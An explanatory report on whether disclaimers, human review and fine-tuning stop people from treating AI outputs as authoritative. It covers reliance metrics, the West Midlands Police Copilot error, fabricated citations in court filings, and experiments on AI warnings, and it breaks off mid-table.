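# Whether disclaimers, human review and fine-tuning reduce the risk of AI outputs being relied on as authoritative

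## What does it mean to rely on an AI output as authoritative, and how is it measured?

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and most workplace chatbots, generate text one likely word at a time. Organisations use them to answer staff questions, draft documents and summarise files, and some of the output is wrong. Organisations commonly name three safeguards against people taking wrong output as fact: a warning attached to the output, a person who checks it, and further training of the model (fine-tuning) on the organisation's own material.

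Suppose a pregnant employee at an American company has to stop work early because of complications, and she asks the company's AI assistant how much leave she can take. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees 12 weeks of job-protected leave in a 12-month period, but the assistant's answer gives her 12 weeks for the complications and another 12 for birth and bonding. She plans for 24 weeks of leave, and her protection runs out soon after the baby arrives. The employee is hypothetical, but Evil HR Lady's *Why the HR Intern Shouldn’t Get Their Questions Answered by AI* (2025), a post on a human-resources blog, criticises a real AI answer that left this impression. The 24-week figure can be correct if the employer counts leave by calendar year and the absence straddles New Year.

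One assistant of this kind went live in May 2024, and the US health department's record of it, HHS's *Ask HR Policy*, classes it as affecting neither rights nor safety. Mistakes about employment can still cost people money. In August 2026, Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) reported that faulty AI guidance had made an Australian worker's hopeless workplace case expensive.

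The three safeguards would act on the leave question at different times. Fine-tuning changes the model before it answers, which changes the answers it is likely to give. Human review happens after the model has written the answer but before anyone uses it, so here someone in HR would read the reply before the employee does. A warning acts last, when the employee already has the wrong answer in front of her, so it can help only by changing what she does next.

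Relying on an AI output means letting it affect a decision, a document or an action. Relying on it as authoritative means letting it settle the question without checking other sources. This does no harm when the output is correct, so the fact that people rely on a system is not in itself a criticism of it. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

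### Doubting, checking and acting

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, separates four things that are easy to confuse: whether the employee doubts the answer, whether she tries to verify it, whether the check succeeds, and whether she then acts on the answer. Verifying the answer means comparing it with another source, such as the handbook, the statute or a person in HR. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't count. A check can also fail. For example, she might see "12 weeks" under both pregnancy and birth in the handbook and be mistakenly reassured.

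None of these steps guarantees the next. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies and logged how people worked with it on quizzes, article summaries and trip plans. One pattern that distinguished those who over-relied most was hesitating over a falsehood and then accepting it. Doubt does sometimes lead to checking, as a participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explained: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People in that study who said they were more willing to rely on the system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated willingness accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A staff survey that finds everyone sceptical of AI is therefore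 a limited guide to how they use it.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. It often is, but people can also rely on advice they don't trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option available. An employee with a leave form due at five o'clock might follow an AI's answer for the same reason.

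A safeguard can therefore change one step without changing the others. A warning is meant to make the reader doubt the answer, but if the same notice appears under every answer, it doesn't tell the employee what to look up or where, so she is no better able to check. A link to the handbook page makes checking easier, but someone with no doubts has little reason to click it. Human review has a second person go through the same steps, and that person can also fail to doubt the answer, or can check it and miss the error. Fine-tuning makes the other steps unnecessary if it makes the answer correct, but if it only makes the answer sound more like the HR department, the number is still wrong and the reader may have less reason to question it.

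### Automation bias and fluent text

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Frequently following a machine's advice does not by itself show automation bias. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will do well, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, that this person is merely complying. They will accept the system's wrong answers too. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because a machine produced it.

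People who tend to accept what they are told can easily rely on a language model's text because it has few of the usual signs of an unreliable source. A colleague who doesn't know the leave rules might hesitate or get the name of the Act wrong. A model picks wording that is likely given the question, so its answer about leave reads like an HR handbook even when it gives the wrong amount of leave. Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated (plausible but unfounded) responses can both be fluent, confident and coherent.

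The error can even be a statement that is true but doesn't apply to the reader's situation. The Fair Work Ombudsman, Australia's workplace regulator, warns in *Using AI for help with workplace questions* that AI answers can mix information from different industries, countries and time periods, so every sentence might be accurate somewhere. A reader can notice the error from the answer alone only if it contradicts itself or conflicts with what they already know, and people mostly ask about leave because they don't know the rules. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning, so an employee who already half believed in the 24 weeks would probably read the answer even less closely.

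### Two measures of reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people follow the advice, but that count doesn't distinguish following correct advice from following incorrect advice. The most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed is the accuracy of people's final answers, but it combines cases in which the advice changed the answer with cases in which the person would have been right or wrong anyway.

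Schemmer and colleagues proposed a procedure that is now a standard alternative. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers keep only cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the question has two possible answers, exactly one of the first answer and the advice is right in each of these cases, and two ratios summarise the results.

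*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person adopted the AI's advice, out of all cases in which the person was initially wrong and the advice was correct.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person resisted the advice, out of all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A score of 1 on each would mean perfect discrimination between correct and incorrect advice, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical goal because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, which is extreme automation bias. Someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The two ratios add up to 1 for anyone whose decision to follow the advice doesn't depend on whether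 it is correct, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that a person can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Participants who saw plain advice had a relative AI reliance of 30 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 72 per cent. In other words, they switched to correct advice in 30 per cent of cases and to wrong advice in 28 per cent, so they were mostly sticking with their first answer. This hardly supports the researchers' interpretation of the 72 per cent as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39 per cent (a borderline result, at p = 0.05), with no significant change in relative self-reliance. Higher trust in the AI went with more adoption of correct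 advice and less resistance to wrong advice, as would be expected if trust mainly makes people follow advice more often without helping them tell when they should.

No single level of reliance looks typical across studies. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), people answered hard logic questions from the American law school admission test with advice from GPT-4o, then a leading model. Without any safeguard, they followed helpful advice 66 per cent of the time and unhelpful advice 56 per cent. Physicians did better in another experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), scoring about 64 per cent on both measures. The tasks and participants differ too much to rank the groups.

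### Why less reliance is not the same as less risk

An invented example shows what the two measures add. Employees disagree with an assistant in 100 cases. The assistant is right in 60 of them and the employee in 40. Relative AI reliance starts at 0.8 and relative self-reliance at 0.4. After the company adds a warning, relative AI reliance falls to 0.6 and relative self-reliance rises to 0.6. Each missed correct answer counts as 1 unit of harm, and each adopted wrong answer counts as 3.

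| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted (of 60) | 48 | 36 |
| Correct advice rejected (of 60) | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | 16 | 24 |
| Wrong advice adopted (of 40) | 24 | 16 |
| Correct final answers | 64 | 60 |
| Total cost | 12 + (3 × 24) = 84 | 24 + (3 × 16) = 72 |

After the warning, employees follow the assistant in 52 cases, down from 72. They also get fewer answers right. Their 60 correct answers match what the company would have had by always adopting the assistant's answer, so their judgement no longer improves accuracy. The total cost has still fallen, because employees adopt eight fewer wrong answers and miss twelve more right ones, and adopting a wrong answer is the more expensive error. If it cost less than one and a half times as much as missing a right answer, the warning would have raised the total cost.

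The employees have not become better at spotting errors, either. Before the warning they followed 80 per cent of correct advice and 60 per cent of wrong advice, and afterwards 60 and 40. The gap is 20 points both times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes this separation formal, with one quantity for how likely people are to follow a recommendation and another for what they lose by failing to tell situations apart. The invented warning changed only how often people followed. At these prices, in fact, employees who ignored the assistant in all 100 disagreements would incur a cost of just 60, lower than either column. When a wrong adoption costs three times as much as a missed answer, advice is worth following only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be correct, and this assistant is right in 60 per cent of disagreements. (The sum leaves out whatever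 the assistant saves in time, or in cases where nobody disagrees with it.)

Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested three safeguards on 400 people. The safeguards tended to reduce over-reliance at the expense of useful reliance. The choice of summary statistic also affects whether reliance appears to improve. The researchers divide the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following harmful advice, and count a higher ratio as more appropriate reliance. In the invented example, that ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.5 even though people give fewer correct answers and the difference between the two rates stays the same.

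### Where the measures fit badly

Both ratios need a first answer from the person, and the employee in the leave case never had one. Asking for one also changes how people behave. Schemmer and colleagues say their method only approximates real behaviour, because people who have already worked through a question are more likely to resist bad advice and may anchor on their own view. Bo and colleagues defend the two-step design, arguing that paid participants who see the advice immediately have little stake in the task and over-rely artificially. They also expect many ordinary users to skip the independent attempt and rely on the model by default. If so, two-step experiments probably understate over-reliance among people who ask because they don't know the answer. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a multi-step design and 20 recruited novices, whereas an organisation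 would want to know about its own staff.

Neither ratio measures whether the person doubted or checked the answer, so an employee who rejects a wrong answer out of stubbornness scores the same as one who rejects it after checking.

Reliance is harder still to score when people adopt only part of an output. In a second task, Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar, then showed them the model's estimate. People relied on it in 80 per cent of trials if any movement towards that estimate counts as reliance, but in 33 per cent if only near-complete adoption counts. Much office work with language models is closer to the bean task than to the hotel reviews, because people can use part of an output. A manager who keeps two paragraphs of a drafted letter and rewrites the third has relied on the draft to some degree, so measuring reliance requires a decision about how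 much counts.

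## How do AI outputs come to be treated as authoritative inside organisations?

In the experiments by Schemmer, Bo and their colleagues, participants knew that the advice came from an AI, but people who act on AI output at work may not know its source. They can receive it from a colleague, in a document with the colleague's name on it, and then they ask themselves whether they trust the colleague.

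Suppose an HR officer, rather than the pregnant employee, asks the assistant about leave. The officer gets the same answer, 24 weeks, and uses it in a guidance note. A manager summarises the note for a director, the director approves the leave, and HR later reuses the wording in the staff handbook.

| Step | What disappears | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| The officer asks the assistant | Facts that the officer left out of the prompt, such as how the employer counts the leave year | Fluent wording and the correct name of the Act |
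| The officer copies the answer into a draft | The notice that AI can make mistakes, the prompt, the name of the model | The officer's own edits |
| The draft goes into a guidance note | The officer's feeling that 24 weeks sounded high | The HR template, with correct paragraphs on either side |
| The manager summarises the note | Words such as "usually" and "in some cases" | The manager's name |
| The director approves the leave | The reasoning behind the number | A formal decision that other people plan around |
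| HR publishes the wording | Any trace of who first wrote it | An official channel, and readers who never saw the note |

This can happen without anyone being dishonest or unusually careless. The notice appears in the chat window, so it isn't copied along with the answer, and a guidance note has no place for the officer's doubt. The manager reasonably expects the note to be right because this officer's notes usually are. Those earlier notes were reliable because the officer knew the leave rules, whereas this number came from the model. Readers who don't know that a model wrote a sentence can't allow for the model's error rate.

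A longer path also gives more people a chance to catch the error, and an employment lawyer who happened to read the note would probably stop it. But the lawyer would have to see the note as still needing a check, and each name on a document is a reason to think someone has already checked it.

Once HR has published the assistant's figure of 24 weeks in the handbook, employees can no longer use the handbook to check it, because the handbook is no longer independent of the assistant. An employee who looks up the figure will find it there, and the assistant will retrieve it too if the company has connected it to the handbook.

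### A football match that never took place

An AI error passed through most of these steps at West Midlands Police in autumn 2025, and several official bodies have since examined how it happened.

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. On 16 October, after hearing from the police, the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets. The decision was heavily criticised, so the group's chair asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing before the group reconsidered on 24 October. The chair wanted information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the Chief Inspector of Constabulary to the Home Secretary.

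The police report cited a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but no such match took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

The force had a dedicated structure for handling intelligence, but some of the report's contents never passed through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. The silver commander, one of the senior officers planning for the match, wrote it. Cooke found that the most senior level of the force appeared to have approved it. The report therefore had the backing of several ranks, even though checking a fixture list would have shown that one of its sentences was false.

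The force also lost track of where the sentence had come from. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the inspectors that nobody had used AI for the report, and repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. The following week he wrote to the committee to apologise. In the letter, quoted by the JC, a Jewish newspaper, he explained that he "had understood and been advised" that the match came from a Google search. The head of a police force got this wrong even when preparing for a parliamentary hearing, so surveys that ask staff how often they use AI and how carefully they check it deserve some caution. People can overstate their own checking, and they can report only the AI text they know about.

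Public doubts about the report began on 23 November 2025, when The Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of its account of disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The newspaper had obtained a copy and asked the Dutch police about it. Cooke's inspectors later checked the account with the Dutch police and against official Dutch reports, and found a series of errors. The West Midlands report put the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, but the Dutch police told the inspectors they had deployed 1,200. It also described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into the river, but the only person the Dutch police knew to have been thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter.

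The evidence does not show that Copilot caused the ban. The report with the West Ham sentence dates from eight days after the group's decision, and the oral briefing on the day of the decision did not include that claim. Cooke put much of the blame on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. However, AI may have contributed more than one false fixture. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query, and senior officers later quoted this material to both the advisory group and the committee. The police's view of events in Amsterdam tipped them towards recommending a ban. The committee does not identify which claims came from Copilot or when someone ran the query, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the original decision.

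The two explanations are compatible, since people who already expect trouble have less reason to question an answer that supports that expectation. The committee criticised the force for failing to do "even basic due diligence" on the information it received, whether or not AI had produced it.

West Midlands Police was considering the use of AI but had not yet authorised it, according to a speaker in the Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*. The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports that the acting chief constable later suspended Copilot and promised training. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and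 did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The officer who led the writing allegedly failed to ensure that the briefing was accurate, and Guildford allegedly failed to ensure that it was scrutinised enough. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings, but the allegations already divide responsibility for one document among people who each handled part of it.

### Signatures on court filings

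An American lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, so the signature should mean that somebody has checked them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers bringing a personal injury claim against the airline used ChatGPT for their research and signed a filing that nobody had properly checked. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists at least six non-existent judgments in the filing, with invented quotations. When the other side and the court questioned these cases, the lawyers stood by them and supplied what looked like copies of the judgments. ChatGPT had generated these too, but they looked more official than its original answer. On 22 June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000.

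A document with several people's names on it has not necessarily been checked by all of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was the local counsel, who works on the spot with a team from elsewhere, and who had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for the errors. On that account, the local counsel added a name to the brief with little chance to examine it.

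AI tools can invent evidence as well as law. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal after ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Errors can remain even after a document is corrected. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the cases cited in a filing were real but the quotations did not exist. The lawyer submitted a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. This made the problem harder to see, because a reader can search for a quotation word by word but has to compare a loose paraphrase with the whole judgment. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The firm avoided a sanction, but the lawyer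 had to pay $2,500 personally. In December 2025, a federal court in Oregon took a harsher view of a similar correction. According to a summary by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them, and the court called this a cover-up.

Courts are better placed than offices to find such errors because the opposing side has a reason to look for them. In October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations in the filings, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. No opponent reads a guidance note or a consultant's report line by line, so its errors may be found only after publication, if at all. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, reported one such discovery at a large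 consultancy.

### What the court database can show about frequency

The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin runs a database of court decisions involving hallucinated content. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The figure in mid-May was 1,455. Charlotin includes a decision when the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, and he also includes some cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

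The 2,334 cases come from dozens of countries, so the problem is widespread. But we can't calculate how common it is from the total, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI over the same period. The count also omits fabrications that no one noticed and those that a supervisor caught before filing. A rise in the count could come from more errors, more use of AI, more suspicious opponents or better searching by Charlotin.

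The recent fall is hard to interpret for the same reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but Charlotin has had the least time to find decisions from the latest quarters, so some of the decline may disappear as more decisions turn up. Charlotin concludes, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

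Most of the American entries don't involve organisations. When Vaquill analysed the database in October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American cases concerned people representing themselves, who have no colleagues to review their work. Another 587 involved lawyers. These cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. In about four in five of them (466), the database lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified", meaning that even the court's decision about the error didn't establish which model was used.

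### How false references spread between documents

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, law professor Haber (2026) examines errors that nobody discovers, unlike those in court cases, which usually come to light. Haber argues that a fabricated reference typically enters a profession through one person's use of a chatbot and then gains legitimacy from procedures designed for human work, such as peer review. Other professionals cite the document that contains it, and each citation gives the next reader another reason to believe it. A lawyer who finds an invented precedent in another firm's brief sees a properly formatted citation that a colleague has apparently relied on, and so has less reason to look it up than if a chatbot had supplied it directly.

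Careless citation is older than AI, but Haber argues that human mistakes vary more than a model's. One lawyer misquotes a case and another misreads a statute, so the errors surface separately and colleagues usually catch them. A model can give the same invented precedent to lawyers at different firms, whose briefs then seem to confirm each other independently.

Haber's best evidence for this repetition comes from programming. Researchers analysed 576,000 AI-generated code samples and found that 43 per cent of the invented software package names recurred consistently when they repeated the query. In a separate case, someone uploaded a package under a name that AI models had invented, and it drew thousands of downloads before anyone noticed. Invented names of court cases or medical studies may not recur as reliably.

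There is now good evidence that fabrications get through institutional checks. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four online repositories. References to non-existent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Screening by preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. The false references were spread thinly over many papers, but they were more common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. The audit measures what got past the authors, so it doesn't depend on an opponent complaining, as the court database does, or on people reporting whether they checked, as staff surveys do.

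Government documents are vulnerable too. In May 2025 the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report with fabricated sources, which AI experts consulted by the Washington Post thought were probably generated by AI. The White House first dismissed the problem as "formatting issues", then released a revised version.

There is much less evidence for the last part of Haber's account, in which later experts build on the false reference until it becomes accepted knowledge. Several of the examples show a different process, in which one source supplies many recipients. Fifteen newspapers ran faulty sports stories from the same AI feed, and Houston's school district approved AI-generated teaching materials with obvious errors for 130 schools. Haber concedes in a footnote that the effect is difficult to prove, because every known example is one that somebody caught. That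 is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. A researcher could test it by counting how many invented references, like those in Yin's audit, reappear in later papers by other people.

Haber also contends, citing a May 2025 news report, that hallucinations become more frequent and more sophisticated as models improve. Charlotin's figures for 2026 suggest that they are becoming less frequent, at least among the errors that courts notice. But if models invent fewer cases and still misdescribe real ones, as in the filing that Brinsa describes, checking only that a cited case exists will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

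### Stakes that change along the way

Many AI governance frameworks call for more scrutiny of high-stakes uses than of routine ones, which assumes that someone can tell at the start which uses are which. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that in a large organisation the stakes depend on where an output circulates. Their main example is an AI summary of a police incident report. The summary seems like an administrative convenience, but a supervisor may later read it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern (a worry that a child or vulnerable adult is at risk). The text has not changed, but an omission that would have been a nuisance in a filing system could now leave someone in danger.

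The Copilot error fits this description well. Looking up a football club's past matches is very routine police research, yet the result ended up in a report meant to support a decision of national interest. The same criticism applies to the classification of the US health department's HR assistant as affecting neither rights nor safety. That may be accurate when an employee asks where to find a form, but it is less convincing if a manager uses the assistant's answer to refuse somebody leave.

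Relins and Birks add that many small uses of AI can together matter more than one conspicuous use. If every officer drafts reports and summarises evidence with AI, the tools influence much of what the force knows about its own work, yet no single use looks important enough to audit. They suggest treating all of policing as a high-stakes domain, and they recommend that police pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have evidence on how it behaves in particular police tasks.

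Their diagnosis is easier to accept than their remedy. If an organisation puts everything in the highest category, the categories no longer help it decide what to check first, and staff with too much to check may check all of it badly. A less drastic response would be to reassess an output whenever someone puts it to a more serious use. The supervisor in the safeguarding case would go back to the original incident report before deciding, while an officer using the summary to sort files would not need to. This only works if the supervisor can tell that the summary came from an AI, so the label has to stay with the text when people copy it. Relins and Birks give no figures for how often routine outputs end up in serious decisions, and without those figures an organisation can't judge whether such rechecking would be occasional or constant.

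## Do general warnings change what people do?

ChatGPT shows a one-line notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Blanchard and colleagues count general warnings like this among the easiest safeguards for an organisation to add, but such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the experiments they reviewed. Some experiments find a benefit, but it seems to appear mainly when people already have what they need to judge the answer. An employee asking about her leave usually doesn't have what she needs to do that.

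### The steps between a warning and a changed decision

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises research on warnings of all kinds, which finds that people first notice a warning, then understand it and then respond. A general AI warning covers every answer, so the reader also has to decide whether it matters for this one. The pregnant employee would have to see the notice, realise that "mistakes" could include the number of weeks, suspect that her own answer contains a mistake, and then look up the rule.

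Sometimes the output contains no warning for users to notice. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports an audit of 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 language models. Only 11 per cent of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations, although 85 per cent recommended seeing a professional. The disclaimer was less common in answers to questions phrased as coming from clinicians (6 per cent) than in answers to questions phrased as coming from patients and caregivers (14 per cent). Twenty-one of the models included it in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 per cent. An organisation that relies on the model to warn its users could therefore lose the warning unintentionally by switching models.

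A fixed notice on the screen avoids that problem, but people get used to it. Bo and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If an assistant answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, 19 of every 20 notices appear beside a correct answer, so ignoring them is usually sensible.

People can also see a notice and misread it. "Can make mistakes" gives no error rate or type of error, so an employee might think of typos or an outdated phone number. Some readers may take the notice as a sign of honesty. One of Todkar's respondents thought the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and became more confident in the information. This is plausible, since people often trust a colleague who admits to being fallible. But the study is exploratory, with 52 participants, and its measure of a disclaimer's influence is doubtful.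 Respondents rated that influence 3.12 out of 5 on average even for paragraphs without a disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for paragraphs with one.

Deciding whether the warning applies to a particular answer is even harder, and people rely on what they already think of the system. Yazan (2026) found that whether people verified an answer depended mainly on existing perceptions, such as prior trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer's properties. Some people checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. The organisation also influences that prior trust. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company that posts the disclaimer also promotes the tool, and if it promotes the tool as reliable or already vetted, staff may assume that somebody has checked the answers.

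Finally, a reader who suspects the answer is wrong still has to check it successfully. Yazan's participants could search the web, but doing so did not predict more accurate answers.

### Two tests of ChatGPT's own notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group saw ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes displayed prominently with the explanation. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it.

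The paper's title overstates its result. Both groups mostly ignored ChatGPT, giving its advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments of this kind, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce, as Kıyak and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is compatible with the notice halving the odds that a student would switch diagnosis or more than doubling them. And because the researchers deliberately wrote cases that fitted both diagnoses, the experiment can't show whether the notice helped students to reject bad advice in particular. There was one hint that the notice made some students think harder about a decision they would have made anyway. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60 per cent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent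 of the others (p = 0.059).

The same notice did no better with members of the public, although there was more room to influence them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 603 American adults. Most read a one-sided, ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group saw ChatGPT's notice directly after the article. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements about the theory, and those who had seen the notice were as persuaded by the article as those who hadn't. The data fitted "no effect" nearly six times better than the alternative the researchers tested.

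Another group first read a much longer warning, a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. They did trust AI-generated information less afterwards, but the article still shifted their views on economics by about as much. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't know enough about the subject to find the flaws in the argument. A warning that a source is unreliable doesn't help readers much with a particular claim if the claim sounds reasonable and they know nothing against it.

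A second experiment involved 620 people and used an article containing invented experts and statistics. An expanded version of the passage again lowered trust. It also slightly reduced the article's influence, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.071), so a modest benefit remains possible. A correction after the article, which identified it as misleading and summarised the criticisms of the theory, did reduce its influence significantly. Only the passage and the correction together brought readers' views back to roughly those of people who had not read the misleading claims. An organisation can't attach a correction like that to its assistant's answers without first knowing which ones are wrong.

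### A warning icon compared with a check

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. One group could choose whether to use it, and another had to. The remaining participants had neither the icon nor the button.

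McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, published by Penn State University, that the icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check. When checking was optional, nearly half did so. That is encouraging compared with the icon, but more than half still accepted or dismissed a health claim without checking it, though this took only one click.

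The comparison has limits. People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, although the compulsory version avoids that problem. The researchers measured how credible people found the information, not what they did with it. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether people would also have become more suspicious of correct answers.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 Germans AI search answers about the 2024 European elections, some with a verification disclaimer and some without, and asked whether they would verify them. The disclaimer did not make people significantly more likely to say they would. People who already doubted the answer were more likely to say so. The researchers warn that cues such as disclaimers may even reduce scrutiny, but their clearest evidence for this concerns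 credible-looking sources, not disclaimers.

Two smaller pieces of evidence give different results. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 medical chatbot conversations and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The conversations also differed in accuracy and tone, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimers. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), older Chinese adults reported a stronger intention to verify after seeing screenshots with a set of safety features. The researchers tested the features together, so it's unclear whether a warning was responsible.

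### Experiments in which a warning helped

Nahar, Seo and colleagues report the clearest success in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024). They showed 419 Americans 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT used a similar notice at the time.

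The warning tag made people more suspicious of wrong answers but hardly changed their ratings of correct ones. With the tag, participants recognised 32 per cent of the subtle fabrications and 57 per cent of the obvious ones, compared with 25 and 48 per cent without it. This is direct evidence that a general warning doesn't have to make people more distrustful of all answers equally.

The study's conditions favoured the warning, however. Participants were rating the accuracy of each answer, whereas people at work are usually trying to finish a task. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, so the warning was true far more often than it would be for a useful assistant. Even with the tag, participants missed most of the subtle fabrications and were just as willing to share fabricated answers as people who saw no tag. This suggests that someone can become more doubtful of an answer and still pass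 it on, although clicking a share button in a survey is different from pasting text into a guidance note.

Bo and colleagues found a benefit on one of their two tasks. They compared three safeguards with plain advice from GPT-4o, using about 100 people in each group. One safeguard was a sentence at the end of the advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another highlighted uncertain words, and the third withheld the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning.

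On the law-school logic questions, the disclaimer was the only safeguard that significantly raised the researchers' ratio for appropriate reliance. Both rates used to calculate that ratio improved.

| Logic questions | Plain advice | With the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
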